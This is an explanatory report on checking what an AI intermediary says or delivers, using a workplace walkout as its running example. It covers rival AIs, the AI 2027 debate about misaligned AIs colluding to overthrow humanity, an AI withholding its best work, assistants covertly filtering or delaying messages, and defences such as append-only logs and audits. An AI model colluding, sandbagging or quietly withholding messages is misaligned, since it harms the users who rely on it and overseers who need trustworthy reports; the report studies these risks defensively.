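Another easy check is to ask the model about both a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and that a user can notice this without knowing the right answer. An employee could ask in one new chat whether the contract allows a walkout, and in another whether it forbids one. If the model said yes to both, at least one answer would be wrong. The check cannot catch a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

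All these figures describe honest mistakes, not deliberate lies. If an employer instructs its own assistant to exaggerate the legal risk of a walkout, another company's AI has no particular reason to repeat the exaggeration. One honest second opinion is then enough to reveal a contradiction, just as sending a message over two channels exposes tampering by someone who controls only one. A rival AI may therefore protect people better against one dishonest controller than the correlations suggest, provided its aims really are different.

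### When rivals have the same aims

Two AIs can push a user in the same direction without communicating if their training rewards the same thing. This already happens in a mild form. Chatbots from several companies agree with users too readily, because companies train them partly on people's ratings and people tend to rate flattering answers highly. An employee who hopes a walkout is lawful may hear from two rival chatbots that it is. Companies that sell assistants to employers may also share a commercial reason to keep those employers happy.

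A more extreme version arose in a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, misaligned AI systems win the trust of companies and governments, and one eventually kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the attacker superhuman abilities but leaves everyone else's defences much as they were. He applied this objection to biological weapons, hacking and persuasion.

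Buterin argued that a less uniform supply of information would help people resist a highly persuasive AI, because no single system would shape what everybody reads. So would an AI that runs on a person's own device and acts in that person's interest. This AI would be slightly weaker than a superintelligence but would examine its claims, so the user would not have to out-argue it alone. An early example is a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone for scams and rumours. Buterin thought it would be very hard to get such tools to everyone in time, but that equipping politicians, civil servants and key company staff, many of whom already consult several AIs, might be enough.

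In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that in the scenario nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The weaker AI that Buterin relies on would have to be trustworthy and nearly as capable as the leading AI, and Kokotajlo expected no company to have one. He expected the leading company to have bought, partnered with or crushed its competitors. Its main Chinese rival would also have misaligned AI, because it had raced just as hard, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese system to advise them anyway.

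Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an aligned AI. But he expected that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who also researches AI takeover, answered that a six-month delay seemed tolerable, since building the physical infrastructure for a takeover or a defence would take years. Davidson concluded that one company's success at alignment could help even if the others failed, and that this was a reason not to merge all the projects into one.

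Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that more competition would not be enough, because even hundreds of companies building leading AIs would use similar methods and data. People would also depend on AI to develop the defensive tools, and misaligned AIs could fail to invent the important ones or make poor versions. When Kokotajlo made a related point, Davidson replied that human experts could list promising defences themselves. If the AI had missed a good one, that would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicious employees could persuade enough colleagues, because an AI that withholds its best work can look much like one with different priorities.

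Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI safety, asked in the same discussion where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it in advance. Gemini had helped Brooks in this way about six weeks earlier, but nobody had built it to do this, and it helped only because Brooks happened to start a new conversation with it.

The outcome of the dispute depends heavily on whether at least one capable AI has aims that differ from the others'. Today's evidence of shared errors does not show whether one does, because two models can make the same mistake about Colombian law and still respond differently when asked to deceive a user. The tests with deluded users are somewhat encouraging, because rival companies' models behaved very differently when given the same conversation.

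### Whether rivals would cooperate

Lukas Finnveden, another AI safety researcher, argued that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Their aims could differ completely, as long as each expected to gain more from the deal than from helping people.

Davidson asked why an AI would make that deal with other AIs instead of with humans. A single AI that sided with humans could expose all the rest. Humans could also offer it a reward that courts would enforce. An AI plotting to break the law could not use the courts and would struggle to make its promises believable. Davidson compared this to revolutionary groups that turn on one another once they have destroyed the rule of law.

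Finnveden agreed that people should offer AIs such deals but doubted the deals would prevent a takeover. People would be reluctant to give away a large share of future resources, and a very ambitious AI might not settle for less. Once AIs were capable enough, people would also be unable to judge which AI's accusations were true. Finnveden expected the AIs to arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover, which would reduce their need to trust one another's promises. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs might pursue useful deals more competently than humans, but thought strong evidence of a plot might still be simple enough for people to understand.

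Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion, thought that humans could not make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they could not check whether it was keeping its side. Any checking tool it gave them might be deliberately faulty. This objection applies mainly to AI far beyond human ability. An informer only has to point people to evidence they can verify for themselves, which seems much more likely to work with weaker systems.

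Existing AI agents can cooperate against people's interests without anyone telling them to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews experiments in which simulated pricing agents learned to keep prices high without communicating. It also describes how competition authorities break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses, and suggests a similar incentive for AI agents. This suggestion is close to Davidson's proposal, but it assumes that someone can tell a true confession from a false one.

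Pricing agents had many rounds to learn from each other's behaviour, but two chatbots that each answer one question from an employee can't do this unless something connects them. The employee can make it harder for them to cooperate by questioning each without revealing what the other said. If the office assistant has invented a clause in the contract, a second AI that hasn't been told about the clause would have to guess it to back it up. This protection disappears if both AIs can read the same mailbox or one can message the other.

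### Running a model on one's own computer

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. Staff can get a second opinion from such an open-weight model without sending their question to any company. It works without an internet connection, and its developer cannot withdraw it or quietly change it on the morning of the walkout. It also has no memory of earlier conversations unless the user gives it one, so staff can easily start afresh.

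A company that runs its model on its own servers could give the organiser one answer and everyone else another, and none of them would know without comparing their answers. A local model makes this harder, because the colleagues can each calculate a short code from the downloaded file and compare codes to confirm that they all have the same model.

These advantages depend on the computer, because a question isn't private on a laptop that the employer manages or one whose built-in assistant reads the screen. A download can also be a version somebody has altered, so matching codes are useful only if the original file was sound. A model small enough for an ordinary laptop is usually less capable than the largest ones, so users gain control but lose some accuracy.

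Running a model at home does not change what it learned in training. The leaderboard on which 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time consisted mostly of open-weight models, and the 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues studied were all open-weight. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, thirty models are worth fewer than two independent estimates. Developers also train open models partly on text that other companies' models wrote, which can pass one model's habits to another. Demski gave this contamination as a reason to expect rival AIs to behave alike.

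Some of these shared mistakes come from gaps in the training data, which adding more models cannot fill. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by chance in training from errors caused by missing examples. Suppose one document in a thousand explains an unusual type of employment clause, and several developers all train on the same thousand documents. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents covers the clause, in which case every model has to guess. With five thousand documents, the chance falls below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can remove the need for more independent data.

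Small models can be good at resisting pressure to agree. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smallest models that Moore and colleagues tested, was the least sycophantic of them all and showed delusional behaviour in about 13% of its replies, a lower rate than GPT-5.4. But when a user talked about harming themselves or others, it discouraged them only 5% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. It may therefore give a sound answer to someone checking another AI's flattery but very little help to someone in distress.

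A local model is most useful for the walkout when the employee asks it for evidence instead of a verdict. If its answer is that the contract forbids a walkout, the employee can ask which clause supports this and read it. The answer may leave out another relevant clause, so the employee should read the rest of the contract too. The conclusion then depends much less on the model's training and much more on whether the employee's copy of the contract is genuine.

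## Institutional records

Institutions keep minutes, registers, contracts, court files and archives partly so that people can settle what was said or agreed without relying on anyone's memory. An employee who doubts a copy of the contract can compare it with the union's. If management promised in March to review pay by September, staff who missed the meeting can use the minutes to hold it to that promise. Anyone who later changes one copy risks being exposed by someone who kept another.

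Much can depend on a single record, such as a police report. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, officers who testify months or years after an incident typically rely on the report they wrote soon after it. Insurers use the same report to assess liability, and investigators study it when someone accuses an officer of misconduct. Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) notes that the report is often the only official account and shapes pretrial detention and plea bargains.

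Records are not very useful for getting people to act at a particular time. Minutes often appear days after a meeting, a court can take months to rule, and neither is a call to action. But a record can establish in advance when people will act and how the plan can be cancelled. Suppose the minutes of a staff meeting set a walkout for noon on Thursday and state that only a signed notice on the canteen wall can cancel it. A forged email cancelling the walkout that morning would have little effect, because everyone had agreed to ignore cancellations by email.

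A record is independent of an AI intermediary if the AI did not write it and cannot change it, and people read it without going through the AI. A record that fails any of these conditions is unreliable. For example, an unaltered paper archive is little help to staff who see only an assistant's summary of it.

### Who wrote the record

An AI notetaker that writes the minutes of a meeting between staff and management typically uses speech recognition software to turn the audio into text, then a language model to condense it and work out who said what. Both steps can add errors. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested a speech recogniser on audio from police body cameras. The software did well on routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes it repeated phrases or missed key details. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that using a language model to correct a transcript can add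 new errors if the model hasn't been trained for that task. It also describes an AI-drafted witness statement that gave a woman "average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview.

*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) measured errors in AI transcripts of 27 body-camera recordings from UK police forces, 118 minutes in total. Four AI systems transcribed the speech, labelled the speakers and listed events such as searches and arrests. The best system got only 5.7% of the words wrong, but it missed or misattributed 27.7% of the utterances. The worst missed or misattributed 47.6%. A transcript can therefore get most of the words right and still omit many statements or credit them to the wrong person. The minutes of a meeting could, for example, record management's promise of a pay review as a request from staff.

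The systems also reported events that the recordings did not support, from 13.6% of the events listed by the best system to 29.5% of those listed by the worst. Another AI model judged which events were unsupported, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 test events.

The recordings over-represented severe incidents, so a notetaker in a quiet meeting room would probably do better. But the systems only had to tell officers, members of the public and others apart, while a notetaker may have to distinguish a dozen named people.

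The usual safeguard is for a person to approve the text. Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports, to evaluate 80 reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. According to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, 20 of the reports came from Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft report. The supervisors could not identify the AI-assisted reports any better than chance. They rated those reports as less accurate, by a margin that would move an average report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, but approved about 22% of both kinds.

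The evidence for that drop is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.038, accuracy was one of several qualities the supervisors rated, and the ratings were not counts of errors. The approval rates are more worrying, because they suggest that requiring a supervisor's signature does little to filter out the AI's errors.

If an error gets through, people need the original to trace it. EFF (2025), a US digital rights organisation, found that Draft One discards its draft when the officer closes the window and keeps no log of which words the AI wrote. A product manager at Axon, which sells Draft One, said this was "by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches". If a report contains a lie, the officer can blame the AI, and nobody can check whether the AI wrote it. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept police reports written with AI.

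By contrast, California's Penal Code section 13663 requires a police agency to keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply.

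The footage is better evidence than either draft. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026) describes a study of thousands of recordings that found evidence that police had under-reported stops. Staff could ask for the audio of a meeting with management and keep their own copy. Handwritten notes may be safer for a meeting where staff plan a walkout, because a recording would show the employer who said what.

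### Who can change it

Forty printed copies of a meeting's minutes are hard to alter because someone would have to find them all. If everyone opens the same file on the employer's server, one edit changes what all forty people see. An append-only public log gives a digital record some of the same protection as paper copies, because anyone can check that its operator hasn't changed or removed old entries.

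The best-known example is certificate transparency, which protects people from fake websites. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. Browsers trust many organisations, called certificate authorities, to issue them, and most of these can issue one for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created a false certificate for Google that someone then used against people in Iran. Google had no public list on which it could have spotted the certificate. Engineers at Google went on to design one, which works as follows:

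1. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually a day. Most major browsers reject certificates that come without such promises.
2. The log calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry. Even a tiny change to an entry produces a completely different hash. The log then combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the root, represents the whole log.
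3. The log regularly signs and publishes its current root.
4. Anyone can check that a certificate is in the log. If the log has four entries, A, B, C and D, a person who has B needs only the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D to recalculate the root. In a log of a billion entries, they need about 30 hashes.
5. Anyone who saved an old root can check that the log has only grown. Suppose it adds E and F. It supplies their combined hash, which together with the old root must produce the new root. If the log had changed or deleted B, the two would not match.
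6. Website owners, or services that work for them, watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

A dishonest log operator could promise to add a certificate and then leave it out. Anyone who has the signed promise can ask for proof of inclusion after the deadline. If the operator cannot provide it, the promise is evidence against the operator. The operator could also show one version of the log to the victim of a fake website and another to the real site's owner. Each version would have its own signed root, so the two people could detect the deception by comparing roots, but they would need a channel the operator does not control, such as a phone call.

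Staff could protect their minutes in the same way. After each meeting, the secretary would add the minutes to a log and pin the new root to the canteen wall, where people could copy it onto paper. Someone who copied the root in April could detect if the January minutes were changed in June. The root does not show whether the January minutes were accurate when they were added.

If the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 let an attacker forge a log's signature, the attacker could publish false roots in the log's name. Roots that people had already written down would still reveal changes to old entries, as long as the hash function remained secure.

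### What people read it through

Some records are too large for anyone to review in full. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long trial in London in which 814 police officers recorded 12,212 hours of body-camera video. One person watching eight hours a day would need about seven working years. Prosecutors and investigators often could not view the footage. AI could make such an archive usable, since every system that Mustafa and Husain tested processed a minute of video in under 39 seconds.

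Their systems attach a start and end time to each event, so a reader can go straight to that part of the video. Mustafa and Husain warn that these timestamps can also make a wrong claim look as if somebody has checked it. Timestamps also don't help a reader find events that the AI leaves out, because those events have none. The best system scored 63 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false events. Princeton Engineering reports that researchers who built a test from 185 hours of US police footage concluded that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini did not work well enough for police agencies to deploy.

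Omissions are a serious risk with text archives too. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant whether management has ever promised a pay review, and it finds nothing. There may have been no promise, the search may have missed it, or the assistant's controller may have hidden it. The employee can't tell which from the answer. Numbering meeting minutes makes gaps easier to see. If the assistant provides minutes for meetings 1 to 12 except number 7, the employee knows to ask for the missing set.

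People can also lose access to an independent copy because of a dispute they have no part in. The non-profit Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, so readers can see what a page contained before its publisher edited it. In 2025 and 2026, many publishers began blocking it because they feared that AI companies would use it to collect their articles as training data.

Reddit announced a block in 2025, and The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* dates a "hard block" by the New York Times to late that year. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cites Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, for a count of 241 news sites. By May 2026 the count had reached 382, according to heise's *Fighting AI training*. Most were local or regional newspapers, many of them owned by five large US groups,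 but El País and Le Monde were also on the list. Nieman Lab counted sites whose settings disallow at least one of the archive's crawlers, which misses other kinds of restriction. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the Guardian lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of what Wayback Machine users can see.

Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes The New York Times telling Nieman Lab that the archive gives AI companies access to the newspaper's content without authorisation. The Internet Archive replies that it limits and monitors automated access, and that each day of blocking leaves gaps in the public record.

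Staff are most likely to notice those gaps in local news. If a factory director tells the town's newspaper that there will be no redundancies and the newspaper later edits the article, the Wayback Machine may have no earlier version to compare, so readers would need a printed copy or a screenshot. The publishers were trying to protect their business, not to make promises easier to deny, so the loss is closer to the gradual drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to deliberate obstruction.

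### How US elections lost and regained a paper record

US elections lost an independent record of votes and then largely regained it. In the 2000 presidential election, Florida officials struggled to interpret punch-card ballots. In 2002 Congress gave states money to replace old voting equipment, and many bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory.

Such a machine fails all three tests because it writes the record of each vote, stores it and reads it back. Voters can see their choices on the screen but not what went into the memory. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) explains that this makes a meaningful audit impossible. If someone demands a recount, officials can only trust that the software recorded the votes correctly.

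Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a principle called software independence to rule out such machines. A voting system satisfies it if any change to the result caused by an unnoticed software fault, whether accidental or planted, can be detected. A paper ballot that the voter fills in and a scanner counts meets this standard because people can also count the paper by hand. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without rerunning the election.

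Rivest also considered other safeguards and found them inadequate. Proving that complex software has no errors is effectively impossible. Officials can test machines during an election, but malicious software may work correctly if it can detect the test. They could have several companies' systems record each vote, but Rivest thought this would be difficult to arrange and unlikely to solve the problem. Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed together, is another reason to doubt that using several systems would work.

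The federal guidelines for voting machines now require software independence, and VotingWorks' *Software Independence* explains how one maker of voting systems meets it. Figures from the Atlanta newspaper AJC and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) show how the equipment changed.

| How people vote | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper ballots marked by hand | about 70% | 69% |
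| Machines that print a paper ballot | about 18% | 27% |
| Machines with no paper record | 12% | 4% |

In the latest figures, 96% of registered voters live where the voting equipment produces a paper record. Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’* attributes this number to the organisation Verified Voting. It is not a share of votes cast. There is some doubt about the remaining 4%, because Sherman (2026), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that only Louisiana still had machines without a paper trail, and Louisiana has less than 2% of the country's registered voters.

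Since 2020, almost all of the growth in paper records has come from machines that print a ballot. The printout protects voters only if enough of them read it. If a machine changed 1,000 votes and 5% of voters checked carefully, about 50 people would notice, which should be enough to alert officials. But each of them would have trouble proving that the mistake was the machine's and not their own. A ballot marked by hand avoids this problem because no software comes between the voter and the paper.

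### How a risk-limiting audit works

A paper record reveals an error only if somebody checks it. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that 49 states audit their elections after the vote. According to the Institute for Responsive Government, these audits may involve recounting a sample of ballots by hand. In a risk-limiting audit, officials keep checking randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won.

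Suppose the machines report that Ames beat Boyd by 60,000 votes to 40,000. Officials choose a risk limit of 5%. This means that if Ames did not really win, the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming the result. One common method works like this:

1. Officials list where they have stored the paper ballots and use a public random method, such as rolling dice, to pick which ones to check.
2. They keep a score, which starts at 1. For each ballot for Ames, they multiply it by 1.2 (the reported 60% divided by 50%). For each ballot for Boyd, they multiply it by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%).
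3. If the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%, they stop and confirm that Ames won.
4. Otherwise they continue, if necessary until they have counted every ballot by hand. The full hand count then replaces the machines' result.

If 60 of the first 100 ballots are for Ames, the score is about 7.5 and the officials continue. If 90 of the first 150 are for Ames, the score is 20.5 and they can stop, having checked 150 of the 100,000 ballots.

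The method works because the score behaves like a gambler's money. If the election was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or 0.8, so on average the score stays the same. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. If Boyd won, the score is even less likely to reach 20. If the machines had swapped the two totals, about 40 of the first 100 ballots would be for Ames, the score would fall to about 0.002, and the audit would almost certainly end in a full hand count.

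The number of ballots that officials need to check depends mainly on how close the race was. About 150 would usually be enough for a 60–40 result, even with ten million votes. If the reported result was 51–49, they would need about 15,000. Officials can check fewer if they compare each paper ballot with the scanner's record of it.

The audit still depends on the paper being genuine and complete. Rivest gives the example of an electronic register of voters that leaves no paper record of who turned up. Officials then have to trust its software when they check whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters. Someone could add ballots and change the register to match without the audit detecting it.

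Staff can use random checks on AI-written minutes too, if they have the recording. Suppose the notetaker misses or misattributes 27.7% of what people say, like the best of Mustafa and Husain's systems. If staff pick ten statements at random from the recording and look for them in a full transcript, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. This takes only a few minutes. But if the only error is in the sentence about the pay review, a random sample will probably miss it, so they should check that sentence as well.

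## Whether people switch channels when one is blocked or quietly filtered

A conversation, a phone call, a rival company's AI or a set of paper minutes protects staff only if they use it before the walkout. People are much more likely to switch to another channel when one stops working than when it quietly drops a few messages. The evidence on blocked channels comes mostly from government internet shutdowns during protests. The closest evidence on quiet filtering comes from an experiment with students in Beijing.

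### Egypt in 2011

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in Cairo on Tuesday 25 January 2011. Early on Friday 28 January the government cut off almost all of Egypt's internet, and that morning mobile phones stopped working in most areas. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’*, puts the crowd in central Cairo at 20,000 to 50,000 on the Tuesday and more than 200,000 on the Friday.

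Hassanpour (2017), a political scientist, argued in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that the shutdown helped cause this growth. Hassanpour compared the two days in detail, using emails that organisers had sent before the first protest. Until the shutdown, the Cairo protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square. On the 28th they broke out across the city, and by six in the evening they had overwhelmed the police. Slee (2011), who reviewed an early version of the work, reports that it counted eight separate protests in place of one.

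In Hassanpour's model, each person joins a protest once a large enough share of their contacts have joined. Someone with hundreds of contacts, most of them inactive, stays at home. After a shutdown, the same person is in touch only with neighbours, and a few active neighbours may be enough for them to join.

To apply the model to the office, suppose eight of the forty colleagues will walk out whatever happens, and each of the others will join if at least half the colleagues they can see have joined. On a group chat, everyone sees everyone, so the others see eight out of 39 walking out, about a fifth, and nobody else joins. If the chat goes down, people see only the four others at their table, and the result depends on where the eight are sitting. If they sit in pairs at four tables, everyone else at those tables sees two out of four and joins, so 20 people walk out. If each sits at a different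 table, the others there see only one out of four, and nobody else joins.

Losing the chat can therefore bring out more people, but in scattered groups, and 20 people are not enough for a walkout that needs 30. A street protest has no fixed minimum, and scattering can help it. Peter Bouckaert of Human Rights Watch said on the day that Cairo's police could not cope with "too many protests in too many places".

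Gerbaudo interviewed 15 middle-class activists, who gave simpler reasons for the turnout. Some people went out to look for a brother or sister they couldn't phone, and others went to see what was happening because state media denied that anything was happening. The shutdown also angered people who had stayed out of politics. One activist described a cousin who had mocked the idea of a Facebook revolution but joined the protests after the government cut communications.

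None of this shows that the crowd would have been smaller if the phones had worked. On 26 January the Washington Institute, a US think tank, already expected more protests after Friday prayers on the 28th. By the 28th there had been three days of protest, and the Muslim Brotherhood, a large established organisation, came to support the movement. Friday prayers could also explain why the protests were scattered, since worshippers leave mosques all over a city at about the same time. Slee found Hassanpour's survey of earlier revolutions unconvincing and objected that the paper blurred social media with mass media. Gerbaudo's interviewees had all taken part, so they could say little about people who stayed at home because they had heard nothing.

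The case does show that a shutdown failed to stop people who were already angry, could see that the network was down and had some idea where to go.

### Iran in 2026

Iran's government went further and shut down the internet on 8 January 2026. Almasi (2026), in *Iran’s internet blackout as media event*, dates the unrest to strikes in Tehran's Grand Bazaar on 27 December 2025, which grew into demonstrations across more than 30 provinces. Georgia Tech researchers found that the shutdown outlasted the one in November 2019, which lasted almost seven days. It was also more complete than the nightly mobile shutdowns of 2022 because it included fixed-line connections. According to McMaster University's *Why Iran keeps turning off the internet during mass protests*, the authorities also cut phone lines, so people who could not send messages could not call instead.

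People could still talk face to face and gather in the street. Some got online through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which the authorities tried to jam. But most people had no other way to communicate over a distance, so families couldn't reach relatives, and protesters in one place couldn't reach those in another.

They also struggled to get evidence out. CounterVortex's *Iran*, a collection of news reports from January 2026, cites rights groups' claim that more than 2,500 protesters had died. Nobody could confirm that toll because of the blackout. By then the government had used deadly force to put down nearly three weeks of protests.

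Approved media had an advantage during the blackout because they could keep publishing while most people could not answer them. ASL19 (2026), a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, examined 48 large Telegram news channels run from inside the country to identify outlets that the authorities had exempted.

The governments of Egypt and Iran both drove people onto the street, with very different results. Hassanpour describes Egypt's army as practically neutral in the days after the police lost control. Finding another way to gather doesn't help people much if armed forces are willing to shoot them when they do.

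### Free access that few students used

A blackout is obvious, but people can live with a long-standing block for years without trying to get around it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when someone removes such a block. China blocks many foreign websites, including nine of the world's twenty most visited news sites. Software that bypasses the block is fairly cheap, and some of it is free. Chen and Yang offered students at two Beijing universities 18 months of free access to a premium version, worth $25 a month, and recorded which foreign sites they visited.

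Of 1,807 students who completed the first survey, 331 already used such software. Chen and Yang divided the rest at random into four groups.

| Group | Students | Free access | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

In a 2018 draft of the paper, Chen and Yang report that only 55% of the access-only group activated the software, which took less than a minute to set up. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free video streaming account activated it within a week. Of the students who activated the software, 27% made little use of it, and fewer than 5% of its active users, at most about six of the group's 313 students, read foreign news regularly.

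The encouragement lasted four months. In the first two months, newsletters told students about foreign news sites and how differently they covered sensitive events, but reading habits hardly changed. In the next two, students could win $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. Those who had activated the software began spending an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

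The habit lasted after the payments stopped. Encouragement raised the share of students who activated the software by 14 percentage points and added 3.4 minutes a week of reading for the average student with access, including those who never activated it. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the group with access and encouragement paid to renew.

The American Economic Association quotes Yang's advice to opponents of censorship: "We need to tell people where to look." The experiment suggests that this may not be enough, because the newsletters told students where to look and had little effect. Students changed their habits after using the site a few times. However, they had all received the newsletters before the quizzes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the quizzes would have worked alone. In the office, reminding staff that they can phone the organiser may likewise achieve less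 than getting each of them to make one practice call.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear kept the students away, since a payment of $2.50 would not have overcome it. When China blocked The Economist in April 2016, students who noticed the block spent more time reading it. Chen and Yang also cite research by Hobbs and Roberts, which found that the sudden blocking of Instagram in September 2014 increased demand for software to get round censorship, and that many new users of the software went on to visit other blocked sites for the first time.

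Reading foreign news changed what students knew and believed. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. The news also spread slowly. A student whose roommate followed foreign news and knew about a sensitive event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

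Most of the students knew that China censored the internet. An office worker whose assistant hides a message may not know that anything is missing, and so would have even less reason than the students to look elsewhere.

### Why small obstacles can be enough

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist, argued in 2018 that Chinese censorship depends heavily on friction. A slow connection or an extra step is enough to make most people switch to something easier, and they have little to resent because nobody has forbidden them anything. Chen and Yang quote Roberts's observation that an ordinary citizen meets "very few explicit constraints", and cite an estimate that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought software to get around the censorship.

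A government can also increase friction when it matters most. Chen and Yang note that China temporarily cut off some cheaper services around events such as its legislature's annual March meeting. An assistant could do something similar on the morning of the walkout and work perfectly the rest of the year.

Friction is especially damaging to a plan that needs most of a group to take part. Suppose thirty of the forty colleagues have to come, and each decides independently. The table shows how the plan's chance of success depends on each colleague's chance of seeing the message in time and acting on it.

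| Chance that each colleague comes | Chance that at least thirty come |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 60% | 4% |

If the assistant ranks the message a little lower or delivers it an hour late, each person's chance of coming might fall from 90% to 70%. The walkout would then most likely fail, and anyone who missed the message would probably blame a busy morning. The real odds could be worse than those in the table, because people who expect a poor turnout are more likely to stay at their desks.

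### Changing minds and withholding messages

The hidden persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues is more reassuring about what a controller can do unnoticed. They translated their results into support for a universal payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect on that measure, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points.

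The topic seldom came up, but that only partly explains why covert argument was weak. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A brief aside in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people much less than a full discussion.

Some participants also sensed what was happening. They rated their chatbot about 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than people using the ordinary chatbot did, and were less willing to keep using it. During the experiment, however, they sent about as many messages as everyone else. This shows that people can keep using a channel after becoming suspicious of it, but not whether these participants would have stayed without payment, because Velez and colleagues were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

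These results are good evidence that a company would find it hard to change its users' politics with a hidden instruction. They are much weaker evidence about an assistant that withholds or delays messages, which the experiment did not test. Such an assistant could interfere every time the organiser writes, whereas a chatbot can bring up basic income only in conversations where it is plausible to mention it.

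Withholding messages also leaves less evidence than covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it by comparing answers to the same questions. A message that never arrives leaves nothing in the recipient's inbox, so an auditor would also need the sender's copy and would have to check when the recipient saw the message.

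An assistant can disrupt a plan by withholding a message, without changing anyone's mind. A colleague who strongly supports Thursday's walkout will still miss it if they think it is on Friday. The small effect of covert argument on opinions is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant could disrupt a plan.

Researchers could test this directly by giving groups of volunteers a task that succeeds only if most members act by a deadline, then delaying or dropping a few messages in half of the groups. The most useful measurements would be how long it took anyone to check another channel and whether the rest of the group followed in time.

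### What people need before they switch

For a group to move to another channel in time, its members need:

1. a sign that something is wrong
2. an alternative that they know how to use
3. a reason to expect the others to turn to the same alternative

In a blackout, everyone learns at once that the channel is blocked, and everyone knows that the others have learned it too. People may not notice a quiet filter at all, and anyone who does notice a missing message still has to convince the rest, perhaps through the same assistant that filtered it. This was easier for the Microsoft employees whose emails disappeared, because a crude keyword rule produced failures that several people could compare.

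Knowing that an alternative channel exists may not be enough for people to switch to it. Every student who received the free software could use it to get round the censorship, but few saw much use in it for news until they had tried it. Staff who have never phoned the organiser may not have the number when they need it.

The need for a shared expectation is easy to overlook because it doesn't arise when two people are checking one message. Suppose all forty colleagues realise that the chat has failed and know that people could gather in the canteen or the car park. If each picks one of the two at random, the chance that thirty or more end up in the same place is about one in 450. More meeting places would lower it further. Extra channels can therefore help a pair of people while making it harder for a group to find one another.

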